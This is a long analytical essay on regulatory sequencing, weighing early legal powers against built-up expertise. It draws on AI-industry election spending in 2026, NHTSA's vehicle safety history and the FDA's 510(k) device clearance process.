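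The 2026 US midterm elections were an early test of whether AI money buys influence. Super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

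In Callander's terms, the industry had money but not public sympathy. It was also divided. A rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $15 million supporting a New York candidate who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million on the other side. The candidate lost to someone who had also campaigned on AI safety. This is a reason to doubt that an industry's political strength rises steadily with its revenue, but one election in a good year for Democrats is limited evidence, and companies can lobby politicians they did not help to elect.

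### Duties without budgets

A legal duty may also help an agency get money. The 1952 mining law required annual inspections of certain mines, and an official with that duty can tell a budget committee how many inspectors the inspections will take. It is harder to say how many people an agency needs to "develop expertise". If the agency misses a deadline, legislators can see this, and outsiders may be able to sue, as they have over Clean Air Act deadlines.

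This argument has the least evidence behind it. A legislature that cares about a problem tends to both create duties and fund them, which makes it hard to tell whether the duties brought the money. Many duties also lack adequate budgets. OSHA and California's technology department, for example, both took on duties without enough staff to carry them out.

An unfunded duty can also do harm, because an understaffed regulator relies more on industry. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns that companies can overwhelm the regulator with technical detail or send only the evidence that helps their case. The regulator must then make decisions it is not equipped to make, and its approval may still reassure the public.

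Supporters of early powers can reasonably reply that most of the early duties should fall on companies. A developer can keep records of its safety tests whether or not the regulator has anyone to read them. If the regulator hires engineers three years later, they can see what the company knew and when. Some of those records would never have existed if legislators had waited for the engineers before imposing the duty.

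### Powers to ask and powers to stop

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from treating all powers alike. Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. In food law, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

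Registration and pre-release approval also differ in how much harm a mistake does. If a law requires developers to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and legislators set the threshold badly, some companies fill in unnecessary forms. If a regulator has to approve models before release and judges badly, it blocks a useful product or gives a dangerous one the government's endorsement. Clerks can keep a register, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes people who can design tests and interpret the results.

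Regulators still need some expertise to use their powers to demand information. Coglianese and colleagues note that firms rarely volunteer more than a demand covers, and that it is very hard to tell whether an answer is complete. Even an agency with scientists and approval powers can be fooled. Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to the FDA to sell the drug Oraflex, which reportedly killed about fifty people in the United States before the company withdrew it. Coglianese and colleagues also advise regulators to look for willing sources before compelling anyone, unless the matter is urgent, because compulsion creates an adversarial relationship that is hard to undo. This is a drawback of legal powers for AI evaluators that now rely on voluntary access.

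The two camps mostly agree on information powers. Winter and Bullock, who would build capacity first, also want reporting rules and audits early. The camps disagree about powers to order corrections, withhold approval or ban. The argument that powers help a regulator learn is weaker for these, but it still applies, because firms sometimes reveal what they know in the hope of softening a clumsy rule they fear. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industry to halve its use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and set up a panel to work out how. Since every firm now needed substitutes, they pooled their expertise and found processes that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%. Governments had set the target before they knew how industry would meet it, although scientists had already identified the danger.

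Most of the case for early restrictive powers therefore rests on a political fear that the chance to legislate will pass or the industry will grow too strong. Coal mining gives that fear some support. Congress let inspectors into the mines in 1941, but its first federal safety standards, in 1947, had no enforcement provisions and expired after a year. The 1952 law let inspectors close dangerous areas, but it exempted mines with fewer than fifteen employees and set no fines for breaking the safety standards.

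### What the histories should show

If legal powers help a regulator learn about hazards, then regulators should discover serious ones soon after they gain the right to obtain documents or enter sites, even with a small staff. These should include hazards that companies had not disclosed voluntarily. If reports go unread until the regulator hires engineers, the powers preserved evidence but produced little oversight.

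If chances to legislate are rare, we would expect a legislature that leaves powers out of a law passed after a crisis to take many years to add them, and usually to need another crisis. If industries gain strength as they grow, successive bills on the same subject should become weaker unless there is a disaster or public opinion changes. An agency's budget should rise after a law gives it a duty or a deadline, and rise more than the budgets of agencies with similar political support but no such duty.

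The case for early restrictive powers also requires that agencies able to approve or ban products before they had experts either used those powers sparingly or could correct their mistakes once the experts arrived. If uninformed early decisions usually became permanent, it would have been better to start with information powers alone, even at the risk of a long wait for the rest.

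## The case that politics, money and courts matter more than order

Some political scientists think the order in which a regulator is built is mostly a symptom of politics. In their view, the groups strong enough to decide what an agency gets first also decide how well it will work, and later budgets and court rulings determine the rest. This challenges an assumption shared by people who want experts first and people who want powers first, that whoever sets up a regulator can improve it by choosing the right order.

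### Agencies built by rivals

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." According to the study notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, he argues that interest groups drive most of the design. A group that has just won a new agency knows that its opponents may control the government in a few years, so it tries to put the agency beyond their reach, even if this makes the agency clumsy. It asks legislators for detailed instructions in the law, professional staff who will resist interference, few political appointees and court-like procedures.

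The losing side usually has enough votes to demand a compromise, and it wants the agency to work badly. It asks for rights to object, appeal and delay, formal assessments of what each decision will cost, and ways for politicians to intervene later. Presidents then add their own controls.

One of Moe's cases is OSHA, the workplace safety agency that started badly. Labour unions feared losing influence, so they obtained provisions that forced the agency to act. Business groups obtained a fragmented structure in return for compromising. If Moe is right, OSHA's haste and weakness were both part of the bargain, and a different sequence was never available.

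*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) starts from the problem that politicians lack the resources to watch an agency closely. According to Wikisum's notes, *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, politicians solve this by writing procedures that make the agency collect and publish information about its plans. The groups that those procedures favour can then complain or sue, so they and the courts do much of the work of keeping the agency on the course its founders chose. *Political Origins of APA* (2015) applies the idea to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets out how US agencies make rules, and describes the act as the first step towards a body of law that favours the status quo.

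Consultation procedures do not always keep an agency loyal to the people a reform is supposed to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors. Despite the consultation procedure, the agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended winners. Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means.

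The same bargain affects how much of its expertise an agency can use. In a model by the political scientist Kathleen Bawn, which Wikisum also summarises, a more independent agency can use more of what it knows, but legislators are less sure what it will decide. A coalition that distrusts the future agency may accept poorer technical judgement in return for predictable decisions.

### How order can look like a cause

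If the same coalition chooses both a regulator's budget and the order in which it is built, a simple comparison between agencies will be misleading. Suppose a country has twenty regulators, ten with strong political backing and ten with weak backing. Eight of the strongly backed regulators and two of the weakly backed ones hired experts before receiving powers. Suppose also that a strongly backed regulator succeeds with probability 0.7 and a weakly backed one with probability 0.2, whatever the order.

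The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 6 among the ten regulators that hired experts first, and 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.2 = 3 among the ten that received powers first. Hiring first seems to double the success rate, although in this example it has no effect.

Political backing is a confounder because it influences both the order in which a regulator is built and how well it later performs. Researchers can seldom observe backing directly, so they often infer it from an agency's budget and powers, which are the things they are trying to explain. A detailed history of one agency can help by showing when its performance changed and what had changed just before.

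### A safety agency without a laboratory

US vehicle safety is a good test because Congress granted broad powers before the government had much capacity to use them. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, trace the history of the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 1966 Congress voted unanimously to let the agency set safety standards for all new vehicles. The agency was supposed to put safety ahead of cost and make manufacturers develop technology they would not have developed on their own. Each standard had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety. Almost as an afterthought, Congress also let the agency order recalls of defective vehicles.

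The law required the first standards by 31 January 1967. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that President Johnson had chosen William Haddon, a doctor from New York State's health department, to run the agency. On 5 October 1966, less than four months before the deadline, the Commerce Department official in charge of transport told senators that the federal government had no research and test facilities for the job (Boyd 1966, *Statement by Alan S. Boyd*). Boyd hoped to have 440 staff by the middle of 1967. Some units would begin with only a director and a secretary. Outside contractors, universities and other agencies would do most of the work that had a deadline.

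The agency's spending grew after it received its powers, from $3 million in 1967 to $19 million in 1968 and $40 million in 1969, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*. This fits the argument that legal duties help an agency obtain a budget, but a Congress that had just voted unanimously for vehicle safety would probably have funded it anyway.

The agency issued standards quickly and had 46 by 1974, covering nearly every part of a car. But many of the early ones only made existing industry practice compulsory, as Congress had instructed for the first set. Harder rules, such as those requiring technology few cars had, came later and met much more resistance.

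### Six defeats in ten cases

Between 1968 and 1978 courts decided ten challenges to NHTSA's standards, and the agency lost six. Three of the defeats came in 1972. The best known, Chrysler v. Department of Transportation, concerned passive restraints, which are devices such as air bags that protect people without any action on their part. The court rejected several objections to the standard but sent it back as not "objective", because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough for manufacturers to reproduce the test.

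In another 1972 case, about tyres, the judges wanted real-world evidence that manufacturers could comply. Mashaw and Harfst point out that this was hard to supply for technology that hardly anyone used yet. Manufacturers could also sue before a standard took effect, when nobody had experience of trying to meet it. In 1978 the agency lost a case over antilock brakes on trucks. Air bags and truck brakes were its two most ambitious projects.

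The Chrysler ruling left in force an alternative to air bags, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Ford had promoted the interlock, and the agency had included it after Ford executives met President Nixon. It appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Gregory (1976), in *Statement of James B. Gregory*, testified as head of NHTSA that people in these cars wore lap belts more than twice as often as before. Congress nonetheless banned the requirement in October 1974 and gave itself a veto over future standards of this kind.

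The same 1974 law strengthened recalls by requiring manufacturers to repair defects for free, doubling fines, and giving NHTSA powers to inspect factories and compel evidence. Courts also let NHTSA win a recall case by showing that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, even if it could not say why and nobody had been hurt. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970, and over 39 million between 1976 and 1980. By NHTSA's own account, no major new standard took effect for passenger cars between 1974 and 1986.

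Recalls probably did less for safety than standards did. A 2008 study for Congress traced only 2.4% of crashes to the vehicle's condition, while better standards can also protect people when a driver makes a mistake. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that American legal culture pushed the agency away from its main task, because judges and politicians distrusted general rules made in advance but were comfortable punishing defects after the fact.

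### Courts, Congress or too few engineers

The order in which the agency was built cannot by itself explain why its recalls flourished while its standards stalled, since the same law gave it both powers on the same day. A lack of expertise might explain the difference, because showing that wheels have broken takes less engineering than specifying how every future wheel must perform. But judges also treated the two powers differently, so the contrast doesn't show whether expertise or the courts mattered more.

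The dates cast doubt on the courts as the main cause. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013) counts the final rules that NHTSA and its predecessors published, including amendments to existing standards. The average fell from 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in 1977–86, but it was 56 in 1973–76, just after the three court defeats. The agency proposed more new rules in 1974 than in 1972, and proposals dropped sharply only after Congress banned the interlock. Recalls that the agency initiated fell after 1972, but they should have risen if it was replacing standards with recalls.

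Even a defeat in court did not always end a rule. After one loss, NHTSA reissued its passive restraint standard with a better crash-test dummy in about nine months. Coglianese found 23 court decisions on the agency's safety rules over more than forty years, and the agency won 61% of them outright.

Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules gives a small correction the same weight as an air bag mandate. They cite a 2004 NHTSA study of how much its standards had added to the cost of a car. About 98% of the added cost in 2001 models came from standards already in force in 1974 or from later improvements to two of them. This is a fair criticism of the counts, but the same study weakens their case. The two improvements, which covered air bags and side impacts, began to affect cars in the 1990s and accounted for about $526 of the $839 total. NHTSA's standard-setting had slowed for a long time,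 but the agency could still issue expensive new requirements when conditions changed.

Funding fits the decline reasonably well. For the financial year beginning in July 1972, the administration asked Congress for $37.4 million to carry out the 1966 Act (U.S. Senate hearing, 1972). Gregory asked for $44.2 million for the 1977 financial year, which was 18% more, but consumer prices had risen by over a third. Coglianese also suggests a more benign explanation, that any new agency writes many rules at first because it has a whole industry to cover, and then fewer.

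Courts may have affected the kind of rule NHTSA attempted more than the number of rules. Gregory described a child-seat standard that had needed lengthy research to develop a reliable test, and he traced the need for such a test to the Chrysler ruling. NHTSA had proposed the change in February 1974 and still had not chosen the test dummy two years later. A week before he described this standard, Gregory had told Congress that the agency's major problems were "substantive rather than procedural". That sounds like a denial that courts were to blame, but he was defending his agency's record.

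The evidence that a shortage of experts caused the decline is weaker. NHTSA issued standards fastest when it was newest and least equipped, though copying industry practice required little expertise. More experienced engineers might have specified the first dummy properly. The best evidence is Gregory's 1976 statement that the agency still relied mainly on manufacturers for estimates of what its rules would cost, and that these estimates were somewhat inflated. Ten years should have been enough to catch up, but NHTSA did not get the money it requested to put crash recorders in cars and collect its own accident data. At least part of the shortage persisted because of later budget decisions.

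Engineers had considerable influence in the agency's first years, so its early powers did not immediately fill it with lawyers. Mashaw and Harfst describe how lawyers and cost-benefit analysts gradually took control in response to hostile courts and politicians, and had it by 1978. The head of the rulemaking office, who had the outlook of an old-school engineer if not the title, ended up at a remote research centre in Ohio.

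Political resistance therefore seems the best explanation for the drop in rulemaking after 1974, followed by falling real budgets. The courts made ambitious standards riskier, and one ruling helped bring about the interlock revolt. The agency's limited expertise made it easier to defeat. Because these causes overlapped in one agency, nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

### What a later majority could and could not undo

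The Reagan administration weakened NHTSA without a new law. It took office in 1981 promising relief for car makers and chose a coal industry lobbyist to run the agency. Nearly a third of the professional staff left under the threat of layoffs, and the budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988. Managers rarely rejected proposals openly. One engineer recalled that the head of the agency kept sending back a proposal for a one-dollar safety hook for rear seats, asking for one that cost 97 cents.

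But the administration failed when it tried to remove an existing rule. NHTSA withdrew the passive restraint standard in 1981, and in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. The 1966 Act was still in force, so an administration elected on a promise to deregulate had to justify the withdrawal under a law that a very different Congress had written.

The strongest reply to the political view is that the order in which an agency receives its powers and staff can limit what later majorities do, even if politics determines that order. Moe concedes much the same. Wikisum quotes him as writing that structural choices from an agency's first period are "normally far more enduring, and consequential" than later ones. If early structure made no difference, interest groups would have little reason to fight over it. Moe describes a form of path dependence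 that the winners of these fights create deliberately.

The protection can also hamper leaders who support an agency's work. Nader complained in *Portrait of a Citizen Activist Turned Bureaucrat* that Joan Claybrook, a fellow consumer campaigner who ran NHTSA under President Carter, could hire or fire only ten of its more than 800 employees.

NHTSA's early powers protected its existing vehicle safety rules much better than they protected its ability to write new ones. Courts readily review an agency's decision to repeal a rule, but they seldom force it to write one unless the law sets a deadline. NHTSA estimated that seven standards from the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of the lives its standards saved in 2002. This is a reason for a regulator to use its powers while it has political support. But the figure overstates what the powers achieved, because manufacturers had begun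 to install all the relevant car technologies voluntarily before the rules required them.

If Congress had spent 1966 to 1974 building laboratories and hiring engineers first, it might have had to give the agency its powers during a recession, over an industry that employed about one in six American workers. But it would also have avoided the interlock, which did much to turn drivers against the agency. This history includes no comparable country that could help us judge which effect would have been larger.

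### Same order, different results

The political view, unlike the other two, predicts that agencies built in the same order should perform differently if they have different budgets or face different courts, and that agencies with similar money, political support and judges should end up much alike even if they were built in different orders.

NHTSA's later history is consistent with the first half of this. The agency imposed more than $530 million in penalties on car makers in 2014 and 2015, according to *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, by the private safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies. Enforcement and rulemaking both declined after the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, left. The order in which Congress had built the agency half a century earlier cannot explain a change over a few years, but it could still affect how much the agency achieves on average under good and bad leaders.

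A better test would compare several agencies that received similar powers at about the same time, before they had enough experts. If the well-funded agencies soon hire engineers and correct their early mistakes while the poorly funded ones do not, money matters more than order. If the well-funded agencies keep their early mistakes, and firms or judges cite the early rules as the reason, order has an effect of its own.

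## Do definitions written before expertise persist? Medical devices at the FDA

The FDA has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938, but it only gained general authority over medical devices (which range from bandages to pacemakers) with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Congress wanted the agency to examine the riskiest new devices much as it examined drugs. For most others, one clause required manufacturers to notify the agency 90 days before they began selling. By the mid-1980s, most new devices, including most of the risky ones, were reaching the market through this notification requirement, which is still the main route.

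The history gives some support to people who would build capacity first, who can cite this as a definition that Congress wrote too early and never replaced. But the FDA knew more about devices in 1976 than that account suggests.

### Experts before the law

In 1970 one professional in the FDA's drug bureau handled all questions about devices. By 1973 a unit for devices and radiological products had 95 employees, according to O'Reilly's *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019). O'Reilly, then a lawyer at Procter & Gamble, was the junior member of the industry team that negotiated the 1976 law.

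These employees had little legal authority over devices. The FDA could go to court against a dangerous or fraudulent device once it was on sale, and courts had let it treat a few devices as drugs. In 1969 the Supreme Court agreed that a laboratory disc for testing antibiotics was a drug, even though it never touched a patient. President Nixon then ordered a review. A committee under Theodore Cooper, who ran the government's heart research institute, found reports of 10,000 injuries from devices over ten years, 751 of them fatal. In 1970 it proposed sorting devices into three classes by how much regulation they needed.

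The FDA began classifying medical devices before Congress acted. Peter Barton Hutt, its chief lawyer from 1971 to 1975, described this at a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). He and two colleagues drew up an inventory of about 8,000 devices on the market, appointed panels to classify them and set up a Bureau of Medical Devices. No law authorised these steps, and Hutt said they were meant to get the attention of the House of Representatives. About 1,000 firms responded to the inventory, according to Junod's *Commemorating the 40th Anniversary of the 1976 Medical Device Amendments*. Hutt then spent two months rewriting the device bill with two congressional staff members and a representative of the drug manufacturers.

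When Congress passed the law, the FDA already had a list of products, expert panels and a small bureau, and its chief lawyer had helped write the text. But the agency had too few people to review thousands of devices and almost no experience of doing so. The panels sorted types of device by risk without examining whether any individual device was safe or worked.

### Products already on sale

When Congress requires approval before sale, it has to decide what happens to products already on the market. Hutt described three earlier attempts. In 1958 Congress gave makers of food additives three years to obtain FDA approval. Neither the companies nor the agency could meet the deadline, and Congress had to pass two more laws extending it. In 1960 it gave makers of colour additives two and a half years, but let the FDA extend the deadline without limit. Fifty years later, some of those colours were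 still on sale without approval. The 1962 drug law, which required proof that new drugs work, exempted some existing drugs and let others stay on sale until the FDA had reviewed them. The agency had 8,000 applications to review, and 20 products were still unresolved in 2010.

The Senate passed a bill that would have given manufacturers up to five years to win approval for a device already on sale. Hutt thought the FDA had too few resources to meet a fixed deadline, and that the bill would give existing manufacturers a five-year monopoly while newcomers waited. The final law set no deadline. It let existing devices stay on sale until the FDA called for approval applications, and allowed new devices like them to be sold on the same terms.

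The drafters, whom O'Reilly faults for omitting a deadline, had seen deadlines fail before and left this one out partly because they knew how small the FDA was. The shortage of staff therefore shaped the law before it passed.

Companies had good reason to get their products into the exempt group. In May 1976, Procter & Gamble's Memphis factory shipped a few cases of hospital gowns, drapes and kits to a customer 38 minutes away in Mississippi. Because the goods crossed a state line before the law took effect on 28 May, they counted as existing devices. The company made a paperweight to celebrate, which O'Reilly still has.

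### Three classes and a comparison

The law sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. General rules on labelling, manufacturing and registration are enough for class I devices, such as incontinence pads. Class II devices, such as surgical mesh, need more, and Congress expected the FDA to write a performance standard for each type, covering matters such as its materials and how to test it. Class III is for devices, such as pacemakers, that sustain life or may pose an unreasonable risk, and for which nobody knows enough to write a standard. A class III device needs premarket approval, so its manufacturer must give the FDA full reports of studies on that particular device. The agency then decides whether the studies provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

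Any new device went into class III automatically unless the FDA reclassified it or it was "substantially equivalent" to a device sold before 28 May 1976. An equivalent device took the same class as the older one. The manufacturer claimed equivalence in the notice required by section 510(k), and could start selling if the FDA did not object within 90 days. Hutt said Congress wrote this section as a reporting obligation, so that the FDA would know what was on the market and could set priorities.

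For class III devices, this was meant to be temporary. Once the FDA called for approval applications for a type of pacemaker sold in 1976, the makers of newer equivalents would have to apply too.

Congress did not define substantial equivalence. A House committee report said that devices with new materials, designs or energy sources should go in class III, but that copies and trivial variations need not. O'Reilly can't remember why the negotiators chose the phrase, but suspects they borrowed it from patent law. Patent lawyers soon worried that a company claiming equivalence would be admitting that its invention was not original. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Rogers, had to write to the FDA to say that the term meant something different in device regulation.

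### A chain of meshes

Suppose that in 1975 a company is selling mesh A for hernia repairs, and nobody has tested it for the FDA. In 1979 a competitor gets clearance for mesh B, which has a finer weave, by showing that it resembles A. In 1984 another company gets clearance for mesh C, which is like B with a new coating, and in 1989 a fourth gets clearance for mesh D, which resembles C but partly dissolves in the body. Each comparison may be reasonable, but D has little in common with A, and the FDA has never asked whether any of the four is safe and effective in its own right.

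Small differences can also add up. Suppose mesh A fails in 2% of patients and each later mesh fails 10% more often than the one before, a difference too small for the available tests to detect. B then fails in 2.2% of patients and C in 2.42%. After seven links, the failure rate is 2% × 1.1⁷, or about 3.9%. If each mesh instead fails 10% less often than the last, the rate after seven links is just under 1%. The equivalence test lets devices improve or deteriorate gradually, and a reviewer who sees only one link may not notice which is happening. Robles (2021), in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, compares this to sweetening coffee one granule at a time, where nobody can taste the difference from one cup to the next but the coffee is sweet after thousands of granules.

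Real surgical meshes have long chains of this kind. Three expert panels recommended a performance standard for mesh. The FDA cleared 547 mesh devices over the next 34 years without making it a priority to write one, according to Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 descendants back to Mersilene, a mesh sold before 1976. Eleven meshes have more than 100 descendants each. Two of these predate the law, and six have no public summary of the evidence. The summaries for the remaining three mention laboratory tests but give no results or clinical data. Outsiders cannot check whether the FDA saw more evidence than it published, though it may have.

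Robles tried to trace the ancestors of 532 orthopaedic devices cleared in 2020 and could follow only about 9% of them completely through four links. The FDA's data systems are also too poor for it to trace the decisions on which current clearances rest, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report the agency had requested.

### Why the comparison took over

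In 1987 the FDA told Congress that full approval took more than 1,200 hours of staff time on average, and a 510(k) review about 20. It was receiving more than 5,000 510(k) notices and about 100 applications for full approval a year. The Institute of Medicine estimated that the agency needed about one more employee for every two devices it moved from 510(k) review to full approval. At that rate, moving all 5,000 would have taken 2,500 more employees, and in 1983 the FDA had 779 for all its work on devices and radiological products.

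Performance standards were even less practical. The FDA estimated that each would take 40 staff-years to write, and it had put about 1,100 types of device in class II. Writing all the standards would have taken the entire 1983 staff 56 years. The law also required five public notices for each standard, and in 1981 President Reagan added cost-benefit tests and White House review for major regulations. The FDA issued no class II standards between 1976 and 1990.

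Other tasks fell behind too. The agency did not finish classifying the devices already on the market in 1976 until 1988. By 1987 it had not called for approval applications for any of about 140 older types of class III device. O'Reilly writes that the industry negotiators had expected Congress to fund the new system, but the money didn't come. Staff fell from 836 in 1981 to 779 in 1983.

The FDA responded by reading "substantially equivalent" broadly. It let companies compare a new device with one cleared after 1976, as long as the chain of comparisons led back to a pre-1976 product. By the end of 1982 the agency had received 19,431 notices and refused 333, or 1.7%. A House report in 1983 found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new class III devices had entered the market as equivalents, without full approval. Officials had turned a temporary reporting clause into the main review, which Mahoney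 and Thelen would call conversion.

Lack of money explains much of this, as people who stress politics and budgets would expect. Congress's distrust of the agency explains some of the rest. Rogers said in 1981 that the law was meant "to be so specific in language that less discretion was left to the agency". But Hutt remembers the drafters using general terms to give the FDA discretion. Both descriptions fit parts of the law, which let the FDA set its own timetable for older class III devices but prescribed the procedures in such detail that they took years.

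More experts in 1976 might have prevented some of the trouble. The figure of 40 staff-years came from the radiation standards programme that the FDA had run since 1971, so someone at the agency might have warned Congress that the FDA could not write hundreds of device standards. But premarket approval for devices was new, and the FDA could only learn how long it took by doing it. Engineers hired earlier would have known more about pacemakers, but not necessarily about how the procedure would work.

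### Repairs that kept the test

Congress learned of the problems within seven years. The House report of 1983 called standards for every class II device a "practical impossibility". That same year, Congress's auditors advised the FDA to require safety and effectiveness data for the riskier new class II devices. The agency and its parent department refused, saying this would change the procedure in a way Congress had not intended. The FDA was now defending the early wording, although in 1984 it asked for discretion over which standards to write.

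The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 granted that discretion and let the FDA use other controls for class II devices, such as guidance on what evidence to submit. It also required the agency to issue an order before a company could sell a device, so companies could no longer treat the lack of a reply as permission. But the Act approved the FDA's existing broad reading of equivalence. Officials had asked Congress to write that reading into law because they feared a court would reject it and push many devices into full approval.

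Under the 1990 definition, a new device must have the same intended use as the device it is compared with, which the law calls the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or, if they differ significantly, the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Companies no longer had to trace the chain of predicates back to 1976.

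The new definition was clearer and let comparisons keep up with technology, but it also made the old clearances more important. According to the Institute of Medicine, each clearance is a precedent that binds the FDA unless the agency rescinds it or takes legal action to remove the device from the market. A company can choose any eligible predicate, even one well behind current practice. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, yet these could still serve as predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, adds that reviewers have interpreted "intended use" loosely and inconsistently, which has let greatly altered devices through.

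Later changes mostly made the process lighter or faster. In 1997 Congress exempted most class I devices from notification and told the FDA to ask only for the "least burdensome" evidence when a device's technology differed from its predicate's. The same law created De Novo, a separate route for lower-risk devices with no predicate. O'Reilly recalls FDA reviewers improvising something similar before the law recognised it. The 1990 act had required the FDA to set a schedule by December 1996 for dealing with the class III devices left over from 1976, but about two dozen types were still using the 510(k) route in 2014.

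If the FDA relied on comparison only because it lacked staff, it should have done so less as staff numbers grew. Staff assigned to 510(k) reviews rose from 120 in 1990 to 211 in 1996. Review times, which had risen, fell back to about 90 days, but the refusal rate also fell, from 2.4% to 0.8%. From 2002, companies paid fees towards reviews. The refusal rate was 3–4% in 2004–09, and the share of notices that companies withdrew or that otherwise ended without a decision also grew.

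This is evidence that the early choice had an effect beyond the original shortage, though the new money came with conditions. The fees depended on the FDA meeting targets for speed, and the FDA could spend them only on reviews, not on monitoring devices after sale. Kessler and Phillips report that some firms which had won full approval also resisted moving their type of device from the strict class to a lower one, because the cost of approval kept competitors out.

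### What happened to patients

In October 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The agency found the lead substantially equivalent on 30 November, and stressed that this was no endorsement of its safety. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

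When Lohr sued, Medtronic argued that federal device law barred her claims. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The Court contrasted the 1,200 hours spent on a full approval with the 20 hours spent on a 510(k) review, and accepted that 510(k) clearance compares two devices without establishing that either is safe.

One failed lead cannot show how often the process lets dangerous devices through, so researchers have studied recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* describes a study of 113 of the most serious US recalls from 2005 to 2009, of which 80 (71%) involved devices cleared through 510(k). A high share is to be expected, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through full approval. Congress's auditors found that 31% of devices listed in 2003–07 had come through 510(k) and only 1% through full approval, while most of the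 rest were exempt from review. If devices from the two reviewed routes had been equally likely to be recalled, about 97% of their recalls would have involved 510(k).

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recall rates among 28,556 devices. At any given time after they reached the market, fully approved devices were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall. Full approval, the longer review, handles the riskiest devices, which would probably fail more often under any system. The higher rates therefore don't show that the longer review makes devices worse, and they are weak evidence about whether equivalence is a good test.

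Comparing 510(k) devices with one another is more informative. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of those with known predicates, 44% had relied on one that had itself had a Class I recall. Devices cleared using such a predicate were about six times as likely to have a later Class I recall as those in a matched comparison group. Matching may not fully account for some kinds of device being harder to make safely. Still, the law lets manufacturers use a recalled device as a predicate, so this weakness comes directly from the test.

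The age of the predicates seems to matter less. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% were recalled. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability about nine percentage points higher than those that cited none. But recalls were slightly less common among devices whose newest predicate was relatively old, perhaps because long use had exposed the faults of older designs. The evidence is therefore stronger against copying faulty devices than against descent from the products of 1976.

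### Replace it or keep it

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that equivalence review could not ensure that devices were safe and effective, and advised the government to replace it. Shapiro, a lawyer at a Washington firm, rejects that advice in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), blaming Congress for an unworkable law and praising FDA officials for making "regulatory lemonade" out of it.

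Shapiro mainly argues that most devices change in small steps. If a company adds a feature to an existing device and shows that it does no harm, a competitor with a similar feature should have to provide data only on how its device differs from the first. Reviewers can then concentrate on what is new, and companies can predict what evidence they will need. Judges do much the same when they decide a case by comparing it with earlier ones.

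Shapiro also says the 20-hour figure is now "mythical". Early notices could be short descriptions, but a modern one may contain thousands of pages of laboratory, animal or clinical data, though the FDA asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of cases. The longer notices are a good reply to the charge that reviewers barely look at devices, but a weaker defence of the chain itself. A higher court can overrule a bad precedent, while the FDA must take formal action against a device before companies lose the right to cite it.

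Kessler and Phillips describe an alternative in Europe, where every device must meet general principles of safety and performance, judged against the current state of the art. A manufacturer cannot satisfy these principles merely by pointing to an older product. But Kessler and Phillips found no published evidence that the private bodies checking devices had kept their procedures up to date. Without evidence that this or another system works better, it is hard to say that the United States is locked into an inferior test.

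Political pressure has also protected the test. O'Reilly recounts that the FDA put some of the Institute's proposals into non-binding guidance and device companies lobbied hard against them. In 2012 Congress ordered the agency to withdraw the guidance. If that account is right, an industry that had resisted strict review in 1976 was defending lighter review 36 years later, much as theories of entrenchment predict.

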